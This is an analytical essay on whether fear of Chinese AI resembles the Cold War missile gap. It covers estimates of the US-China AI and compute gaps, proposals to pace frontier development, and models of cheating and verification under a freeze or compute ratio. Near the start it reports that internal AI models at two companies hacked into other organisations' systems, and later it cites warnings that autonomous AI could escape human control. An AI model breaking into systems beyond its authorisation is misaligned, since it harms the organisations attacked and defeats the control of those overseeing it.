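| Score difference, Bloomberg Intelligence | Around 3 per cent, October 2026 | United States, narrowly | Easy tests, and timing of releases |
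| Share of compute in public data | China about 15 per cent, March 2025; 8 to 26 per cent if the data favour one side | United States | Most of the world's chips are missing from the data |
| Large data centres | Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, November 2026 | United States | Only one site from each country |
| Electricity generation | China produces more than twice as much | China | Most of it has nothing to do with AI |
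| New industrial robots | 54 per cent of the world's total in China, 2024 | China | Many use little AI |
| Use on OpenRouter | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, October 2026 | China | One platform, with users who care about price |

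## The argument that fear of Chinese AI is a new missile gap

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal AI models had hacked into other organisations' systems. By early September more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately slowing the most advanced work, particularly the use of AI to build better AI, so that people have time to learn to control the results. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which favours pacing, notes that the letter did not define how it would work.

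Opponents reply that China would carry on and win the race. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, answers that this misreads Beijing's capabilities. To get from that thesis to a case for pacing, one needs three premises:

1. Americans overrate Chinese AI.
2. China is too weak to take the lead if the United States slows down.
3. The mistaken fear of a Chinese lead is what keeps the United States from slowing down.

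Vagle, a law student at Stanford University, directly addresses China's capabilities. The comparison with the missile gap adds a premise about how the fear affects policy.

### Whether Americans overrate China

Some Americans do overestimate Chinese AI. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) said in May that Chinese developers had "closed the gap", although CAISI's evaluation that spring put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind.

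But prominent opponents of a slowdown accept that the United States is ahead. On 8 September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Yet according to a June Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, he has described China as second and "trailing substantially". The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues against agreements on the grounds that China knows it is behind in AI models and chips, and therefore gains by slowing everyone else. It expects the law to make American companies obey a treaty, and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies do not.

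Others believe the gap is narrow but have doubts about racing. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from 12 to 14 months. It doubts that any lead would be decisive, citing the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted just four years.

Correcting the estimate of the present gap would probably not change any of these people's minds. Bessent's stated reason is what China would do, and evidence that China is further behind would not rebut it. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, disputes that reason directly in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, where he calls the belief that China would keep racing "complete BS". The US government could learn more about China's intentions by asking Beijing, as the Center for American Progress recommends.

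### Whether China would overtake a slower United States

The fear is mainly about the future. In a *Washington Post* column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that an AI gap would be more dangerous than a missile gap ever was. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead, the United States could have built missiles faster. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind might never catch up. Thiessen takes this argument from Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril.

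The mechanism is plausible, but it favours whichever country is ahead. It would hurt the United States only if an American slowdown were deep or long enough for China to take the lead, after which China would refuse to slow down in turn. A freeze that both countries observed would keep the United States ahead. A freeze could give China the advantage, as Thiessen warns, only if China cheated or did not take part.

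Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes the most developed case that the United States can slow down safely. Parrack argues that the American advantage lies less in being a few months ahead in research than in having about nine times as much compute as China. More compute lets a country run more experiments at once and use more AI in its economy or armed forces. As AI does more of the research, more compute also increasingly makes that research faster.

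Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong. The first is that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate. A rough calculation suggests that this would not be enough for China to catch up, since four American companies splitting nine units of compute equally would each have 2.25, more than double China's total. The second, more serious risk is that export controls fail during the slowdown, because the whole argument depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute. The third is that the United States loses its lead by accident, which is easier when nobody knows exactly how large the lead is.

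The ratio is an estimate. Public data for March 2025 put it at about five to one, while Anthropic cites a study that puts it at about eleven to one if the United States tightens its controls. Even five to one is a large advantage, so the United States seems able to slow down moderately and stay ahead as long as the controls hold. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but insists that Washington also make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint.

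### Whether the fear is what prevents a slowdown

Bessent gave China as the reason not to pause, but an administration that dislikes regulation might have refused to slow AI even if China had no AI industry. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that one of President Trump's first acts in office was to cancel safety reporting requirements for AI companies. He did so before Congress became alarmed about R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, although talk of a race with China is older. In November 2026 Trump still opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

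The same administration has nevertheless restrained American companies when it saw an immediate danger. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system that amounts to licensing for the most advanced models. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese models with downloadable weights were exempt. Officials who feared China most would hardly have restricted only American models, so that fear is at most one influence on policy.

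### Wanting both restraint and a lead

Anthropic has called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", and it also warns about China. Its *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States secures a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the gaps in its chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up or even take the lead.

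These are conditional projections, as the early missile estimates were. But the missile projections were based on the Soviet Union having a hidden strength, whereas Anthropic thinks China is weak without American chips. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The danger in the second scenario comes from American policy. Anthropic's warning is therefore a poor match for the missile gap, though a reader who remembers only that China might overtake the United States could easily mistake it for one.

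In an essay on pacing the frontier, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warns that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control and that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in the essay. Bauschard calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks which capabilities such a lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last.

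The questions are fair, but the two concerns are compatible. In terms of the freeze condition set out earlier, Amodei thinks that both racing and losing the race could be very harmful. Someone who believes this should want a limit that binds both countries and oppose slowing down alone.

Anthropic's view of timing is harder to defend. The company expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large lead. That may be true of sharing safety research, but the Soviet refusal of a freeze in 1964 suggests that a large lead makes a freeze harder to negotiate, since the side that was behind would not agree to stay there.

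### Chinese views of the lead and of American proposals

Chinese judgements of who is ahead vary by speaker. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared reactions to DeepSeek's R1 in China and the United States. The state news agency Xinhua celebrated it as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. On Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, engineers who cheered the model also pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

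Specialists tend to be more cautious than state media. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported in January that industry figures were playing down the idea that China was about to take over. After Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side set up a Gatling gun.

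Chinese military researchers, for their part, fear that American AI could help to locate and destroy China's nuclear force, according to a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies described in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). This fear is also partly a projection, and the researchers could be overrating American AI. Each country may therefore be preparing for a stronger rival than it actually faces.

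President Xi has said that AI must always stay under human control. The clearest Chinese response to American proposals came around the start of September, when the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for talks. CCTV wanted the two countries to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also demanded that the United States first prove that any rules would bind its own companies, and it named Anthropic as one Washington should investigate.

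CCTV's first condition would guard against an American attempt to lock in a lead, though CCTV did not directly accuse the United States of making one. Beijing already regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold back Chinese development. A Chinese official who read *2028* would find a supporter of pacing hoping to "lock in" a lead of up to two years. The official might reasonably wonder whether pacing was meant to keep China behind, even if its supporters sincerely wanted to make AI safe.

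### Who produces the estimates

Most of the people who describe the gap have something to gain from how large it appears. American AI companies can cite a close Chinese rival when they ask for government support or lighter rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Nvidia loses customers to export controls, so it gains if people believe that the controls do not hold China back.

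Officials can use the same claims to obtain budgets or new restrictions. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, points to a January memorandum in which the defence secretary ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture, without arguing that there is one. Liu and Widder describe how such claims can sustain themselves. The United States restricts chips, a Chinese company does well with weaker ones, and American officials take this as evidence of leaks that justify further restrictions. Xinhua instead concluded from the same chips that the blockade had failed.

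Chinese companies that are raising money want to look close to the frontier, while those seeking state support or American chips have reason to stress how far behind they are. Supporters of pacing also have an interest in describing the American lead as wide, because a wide lead makes their proposal look less risky.

A source's interest in a figure is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is wrong. During the missile gap, the US Air Force had the most to gain from high forecasts, but the Army's and Navy's forecasts in early 1960 were also far too high, even though both services competed with the Air Force for money.

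A more useful question is whether someone else can repeat the measurement. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. That is largely true of unreleased models, but CAISI and its British counterpart have run their own tests of released Chinese models.

### The two gaps compared

| | Missile gap, 1957–61 | AI gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The fear | The Soviet Union was ahead or soon would be | China would overtake if the United States slowed down |
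| Published or official estimates | 140 to 200 Soviet launchers forecast for mid-1961; the true figure was four | Chinese models roughly two to 18 months behind |
| What analysts could examine | Missile tests and a few photographs | Models that Chinese companies release |
| Who kept evidence secret | The Soviet government, and the CIA with its U-2 photographs | AI developers and governments in both countries |
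| What could settle the matter | Satellite photographs of launch sites | No single source |

In both cases people presented a projection as a fact about the present and benefited politically at home from doing so. Secrecy also made the error harder to correct. Eisenhower had photographs that undermined the claim of a bomber gap but could not show them to Congress. American AI companies may have unreleased models that would make their lead look wider, and they have commercial and security reasons not to reveal them.

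The biggest difference is that the missile forecasts were wrong about who would be ahead. Estimates of the AI gap vary widely, but nearly all of them put the United States ahead in the most capable models. Most of the exceptions use another measure. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, for example, argues that China may be years ahead in putting AI to use across its economy.

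Outsiders can also download and test many Chinese models, whereas American analysts could not test Soviet missiles. This source of evidence may shrink, because Anthropic reports that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves. Satellites would be a poor substitute because they can photograph a data centre but not the software running inside it. They are therefore unlikely to end this argument as the Corona flights of 1960 and 1961 ended the one about missiles.

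Agreement that China is behind would not remove every reason to fear its AI. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, an Anthropic official observes that the gap could stay at six to nine months while Chinese models became capable enough to be dangerous. Similarly, even the small missile force that the Soviet Union actually had could have destroyed American cities. One can therefore accept Vagle's thesis that China would not win the race and still be seriously concerned about Chinese AI.

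### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the Washington summit, the United States suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, but no major breakthroughs.

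In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on the safety risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders reached an agreement, but Xinhua's account does not use the phrase "minimum guardrails". Even in BigGo Finance's account, the guardrails concern safety management and do not limit models or compute.

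The United States had tightened its chip export restrictions just before the meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the threats to improved relations. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

CCTV's post had raised the possibility of jointly testing, and perhaps regulating, AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. But as of 20 November 2026 the two governments had not opened formal negotiations on any AI limit, whether a freeze, a ratio or a ceiling, so a dispute over the baseline cannot yet have blocked such a limit.

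## What uncertain estimates would do to an AI freeze or ratio

If the United States and China negotiated a limit on AI, the effect of a wrong estimate would depend on what they limited. A freeze on capability would fix the gap between their best models, while a freeze on compute would fix the gap between their stocks of chips. A compute ratio would also need a figure for those stocks and would keep applying it as they grew.

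### A freeze on capability

Under a freeze on capability, both countries would stop building more capable models and keep using the ones they had. Whether either government considered this fair would depend on how far ahead or behind it believed it was.

If the gap is two or three months, as Zhang Yaqin said in October, Chinese leaders could present a freeze as near parity. Americans would object, because they would be giving up the chance to extend their lead with a much larger stock of chips, and they might worry that an unreleased Chinese model had already put them behind. If the gap is 18 months, the upper end of Liang Wenfeng's range, a freeze in December 2026 would hold Chinese companies at about the level American ones reached in June 2025, and Beijing would feel trapped. China would also be clearly behind if the gap is eight months, as CAISI estimates.

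Under the freeze condition set out earlier, Beijing might still accept a freeze, depending on what it expected from racing. A Chinese government that believed DeepSeek's projection of a nine-month lag without distillation might be glad to freeze the gap at six months, while one that expected Chinese chips to improve quickly would rather keep racing.

The terms would also have to settle which models count and whether Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models. If unreleased models raised the true lag from eight months to 11, as in the earlier example, a freeze on all models would preserve the 11-month lag without Beijing being able to tell. If Chinese companies could keep learning from American models, China would slowly rise to the American level, and the freeze would then hold both countries to the same limit.

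A wide gap can be the reason for a deal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company is building AI that can do almost all remote work, while the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless American development slows. The resulting agreement mostly restrains and monitors the United States, and it might also give China the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

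### A freeze on compute

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The world total was about 20 million "H100-equivalents" (the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed), so China's share was about one million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the figure at 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. (In a companion article, ChinaTalk reached almost the same figure by estimating how much computing China's AI work needs, which involves more guesswork.) The larger count adds four kinds of compute.

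| How China gets the compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Epoch AI's ownership count excludes smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Removing the same items from ChinaTalk's total leaves about 1.2 million, close to Epoch AI's figure, though the two counts are not independent because ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI. So most of the disagreement is about what to include. Negotiators can bargain over whether to count rented chips, as they did over the unfinished *Mutsu* in 1921, but not over how many chips were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million had been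 smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would account for most of the AI compute in the country.

China has also published its own figure. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the country's trade promotion council, reports 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. One PFLOPS is a million billion calculations per second. According to Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about one PFLOPS. The total is therefore equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China. The two figures may be close partly by chance, because the Chinese government may count types of chip that ChinaTalk ignores. In a treaty declaration, Beijing would also have to decide whether to list the smuggled chips, and so admit to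 evading American controls, or omit them and risk inspectors finding them.

If the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's compute, or 15 million H100-equivalents, it has between three and 15 times as much as China. Anywhere in this published range, Beijing could argue that a freeze would make its inferiority permanent.

China might still prefer an early freeze to a late one. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's output of AI compute, already a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, could fall to around 1 per cent of it by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. On that projection, each year of delay would leave China with a smaller share to freeze. American export policy could reverse this trend. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calculates that rules issued in January could have allowed sales to China of as many as two million H200s, each with about the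 same arithmetic performance as an H100. That would have tripled the Chinese stock that Epoch AI counts.

An American official might object to a compute freeze because China could pool its chips in a single project, the first of Parrack's worries. Partly for that reason, the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, once forecast that the United States would lead by only three to six months with five times China's compute. Google now owns about five million H100-equivalents, the most of any company. A Chinese project that pooled every chip would have a fifth as many by Epoch AI's count, and nearly as many at the top of ChinaTalk's range, although ChinaTalk doubts that China could use its rented chips for large training runs.

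### A fixed ratio of compute

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues against any binding agreement, partly because there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage" in AI. This is a good objection to a ratio of models, since a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do. Chips are easier to compare, but the H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their arithmetic is slow. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models, so a negotiator could defend counting them as either 224,000 or 1.5 million.

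Suppose the two governments agree on a unit and cap China's compute at a fixed ratio to America's, set at the ratio on the day they sign. The United States starts with 15 million H100-equivalents and later has 60 million.

| Figure used for the baseline | China at signature | Ratio, US to China | China's limit once the US has 60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, about 5 per cent of the world total | 1.0 million | 15:1 | 4.0 million |
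| China's declaration | 1.6 million | 9.4:1 | 6.4 million |
| ChinaTalk, median | 2.8 million | 5.4:1 | 11.2 million |
| Older share of 15 per cent | 3.0 million | 5:1 | 12.0 million |
| ChinaTalk, top of range | 4.8 million | 3.1:1 | 19.2 million |

The 15 per cent share comes from partial data from March 2025, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund still quotes it. Under a ratio, the difference between 5 and 15 per cent amounts to two million H100-equivalents at signature and later to eight million, which is more than Google owns today. Under a freeze, the error would stay at two million.

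A ratio based on a wrong estimate would also cause trouble as soon as the treaty took effect. If the treaty set a ratio of 15:1 and China had access to 2.8 million chips, it would have to give up 1.8 million, while a ratio of 5:1 would let a China with one million triple its stock before reaching the limit. Much would also depend on which country's total rented chips counted towards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in South-East Asia on contracts of five to seven years, so the problem would outlast the latest American restrictions.

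*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. The four that specify limits all use absolute limits, which do not depend on each country's share.

### How Gan's model connects the gap to cheating

Even an agreement that ignores national shares has to hold after both countries sign it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much time one country would have to respond if the other cheated. Gan assumes that a leader and a follower have both paused work on capability, and that the follower secretly starts again.

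Each month, the follower closes a fixed amount of the gap through its own research and a fixed fraction of the remaining gap by learning from the leader, for example through distillation or published methods. Learning therefore helps less as the gap shrinks. The follower has to close the last part of the gap through its own research, so catching up with a leader that has stopped takes longer than the original lag.

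Gan assumes for this calculation that the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, and that its own research runs at a constant speed. The catch-up time, *T*∗, is then related to the lag by

*T*∗ / lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 3.9, learning supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress and the formula gives 2. A follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. With no learning at all, it would need only six.

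The catch-up time is also the time available to catch a cheat. If the leader finds out and restarts before then, it is still ahead. Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose a real violation. The chance of exposing one within *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*).

Whether that chance is high enough depends on what each outcome is worth. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if they race. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. With a 32 per cent chance of exposure, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. If the chance is higher, cheating is worth less than complying.

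A 32 per cent chance of exposure within 12 months requires a monitoring rate, *m*, of 0.032 a month, and a shorter window requires a higher rate. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times *m*, and cooperation yields only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. At that rate, the chance of exposure takes 6.89 months to reach 32 per cent. If the follower could catch up sooner than that, no monitoring rate would be both high enough to deter it and low enough for both countries to accept.

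Gan invented these payoffs for illustration. At the minimum level of monitoring that passes the test, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Many governments would want better odds and would have to pay for more monitoring to get them.

### What happens when the inputs change

Gan takes the lag from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Nobody has measured *u*, so Gan works backwards from the one-year estimate and gets a *u* of 15.8 for a lag of four months, 3.9 for six and 1.4 for eight.

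But the 12-month figure is itself a guess. If the lag and *u* vary separately instead, the formula gives the following catch-up times.

| Lag | *u* = 1.4 | *u* = 3.9 | *u* = 15.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| Lag needed for 6.89 months | 4.6 months | 3.5 months | 2.3 months |

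The results run from six months to 24, and the lowest fails the test of 6.89. Plausible inputs can therefore imply either a workable agreement or none. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag passes for all three values of *u*. The estimate from DeepSeek's researchers, three to six months, passes throughout if Chinese developers learn nearly everything from American ones, but its lower end fails for the other two values. Zhang's estimate of two months fails for all three. Two governments could therefore apply the same test to the same treaty and disagree about whether it was enforceable, only because their estimates of the lag differed.

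This calculation applies a simplified formula to an example with assumed payoffs, so the 6.89-month threshold is only illustrative. The formula is more reliable than the assumed payoffs. In Gan's fuller model, where research speeds up over time, a follower that is six months behind and gets 61 per cent of its progress from learning catches up in 9.1 months, compared with 9.3 months under the formula.

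Estimates of compute matter to the same test because compute affects the speed of the follower's own research. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute for research doubles its speed. On that assumption, a catch-up time of 12 months fits only if the follower's own research is as slow as it would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Published counts put China's share far higher, at about 7 per cent of the American total according to Epoch AI and 19 per cent according to ChinaTalk. Gan's results for stronger followers, all six months behind, come close to both figures.

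| Follower's own research, as the share of the leader's compute that would produce it | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 per cent (main example) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| About 7 per cent | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| About 18 per cent | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 100 per cent | 4.4 months | Never |

If a chip produced as much research in China as in the United States, the agreement in the example would last eight months on Epoch AI's count and less than three months on ChinaTalk's. Chips in China probably produce less, since many companies share them and much of their capacity serves customers. Still, a disagreement about chips could undermine a freeze on capability even if the agreement doesn't mention chips.

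Beliefs about who would win a race also affect how long an agreement would last. In Gan's main example, each country has half the control over the outcome. If the leader could expect 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would fail after 10.8 months instead of 18.9. At 60 per cent, it would last less than three months.

### Why a correct baseline goes out of date

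Even if both governments' estimates are correct on the day they sign, a freeze may not preserve the follower's catch-up time. In Gan's main example, both sides stop improving their models and the gap between them stays the same, but the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 after a year of full compliance and 5.74 after two years.

The agreement fails because compute keeps growing, which the example assumes it does by doubling every six months. A secret project launched in the second year would have far more chips behind it, even though the follower's models are no better than before. Deterring the project therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If compute doubled every three months instead, the agreement would fail after 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last until month 31.8,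 near the end of the planned three-year pause, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would be the hardest to deter. It would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Chip exports that brought China's compute closer to that of the United States would therefore make a later freeze on capability harder to enforce, even if the gap between the two countries' models did not change.

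SALT I had a similar weakness, since its count of launchers stayed correct while warheads were added to each launcher. For AI, the obvious answer is to freeze compute as well as capability. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would then stop shrinking, but negotiators would need to count chips, which a freeze on capability alone had seemed to make unnecessary.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Plan A, the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040. Plan A relies on declarations of compute, which inspectors would check. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust the baseline declarations, and that no inspection can give a state a reason to stay in once relative power has changed. Gan's figures support the second point. The AI Futures Project itself warns that unused compute could pile up during an international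 pause and lead to very fast progress when the pause ended.

The model may overstate the problem. In Gan's main example, a follower could cheat for the whole three years while the leader waited. The follower would overtake the leader's frozen models, but the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and would do so less than four months after restarting. The shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it to win a confrontation.

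### Whether a shared danger makes the gap irrelevant

Some supporters of a pause think it matters little how many months ahead or behind a country is. In Gan's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's pessimistic view of the danger, a race at full speed has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A mutual pause of two years lowers that to 7 per cent, if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other. A government that believed these numbers would hardly refuse to sign because it was eight months behind rather than two. In terms of the freeze condition, racing would be so dangerous that almost any present share would be worth keeping. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI arguing that a treaty guaranteeing that other nations would stop should be "something that China will want to see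 as well".

One reply is that who leads matters a great deal. Anthropic warns that if China overtook the United States, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and the best models would allow "automated repression at scale". Someone who fears this as much as a catastrophe will still want to know how long the American lead would last if an agreement were broken.

Gan's model suggests that extreme danger weakens enforcement. The agreement holds because the leader threatens to restart if it catches the follower cheating. But if racing is 80 per cent likely to end in catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused and fall behind. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. The agreement would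 therefore need some other means of enforcement for the first six months.

A lower risk does not solve the problem either. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, the leader's threat is believable from the start, but the two countries gain less from cooperating and are willing to pay less for monitoring. The agreement then fails almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

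Fear of a common catastrophe could lead two governments to sign an agreement without settling who is ahead. But both would need to have that fear, and estimates of the danger vary even more than estimates of the gap between the two countries. After signing, each government would still need to know how quickly the other could catch up.

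## Building a baseline for AI, or agreeing without one

If two governments wanted to limit AI but disagreed about who was ahead, they could build a baseline together by declaring their chips and checking each other's declarations. Alternatively, they could choose terms that depend less on a baseline.

Plan A is the main worked example of the first approach. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, the two governments begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, locating the existing ones, and moving them into data centres that each side can audit.

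Plan A is written as a story, so it leaves out most of the treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft agreement. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

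### Declaring chips and sites

Under the MIRI draft, each government has 120 days to list every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. The list gives the type, number and location of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments must update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so a government cannot explain missing chips by claiming they broke.

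The cut-off of 16 H100s follows from the draft's limits on training. The draft bans training runs that take more than 10²⁴ calculations, or FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so they reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. An undeclared cluster just under the cut-off would therefore have to run for two years to break the ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to declare anything.

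### Checking the declaration against other records

Sales records are the obvious place to start, because so few companies design and make advanced chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified which buildings house the chips for only about 15 per cent of them, although it looked only for the largest sites. Governments could do better, since they can demand company records and question the technicians who build data centres.

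Customs records are least reliable for counting smuggled chips, which appear in them as legal exports to other countries. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Indictments and press reports account for fewer than half of them.

The two governments would then have to explain any discrepancies. Suppose Beijing declared 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure it has already published, while American analysts expected the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. The missing 200,000 might be chips that failed before the treaty, or types that only one side counts. Paperwork could settle either of those questions. But the chips might also be in 20 secret data centres of 10,000 each, which only a search could rule out.

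A chip declaration would probably be easy to confirm for most of the compute, because it is in large data centres that satellites can see, like the missile silos they had counted before SALT II. The rest is in small clusters and would probably be hard to confirm, just as nobody could count the soldiers at the MBFR talks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares it with less intrusive checks, such as video tours that an auditor directs remotely. A newer method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This can show that a declared chip has not moved, but it cannot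 find a chip whose owner never connects it.

Limits would begin last, perhaps much later than the other steps. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment that Plan A relies on would take one or two years to develop. Until it was ready, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips, or the owners would have to switch them off.

### How small a hidden site can be

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. These features are less distinctive at smaller sites.

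| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling, as seen from above | Chance of detection if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | A very large plant | Very high |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for a building of 2,000 square metres | High |
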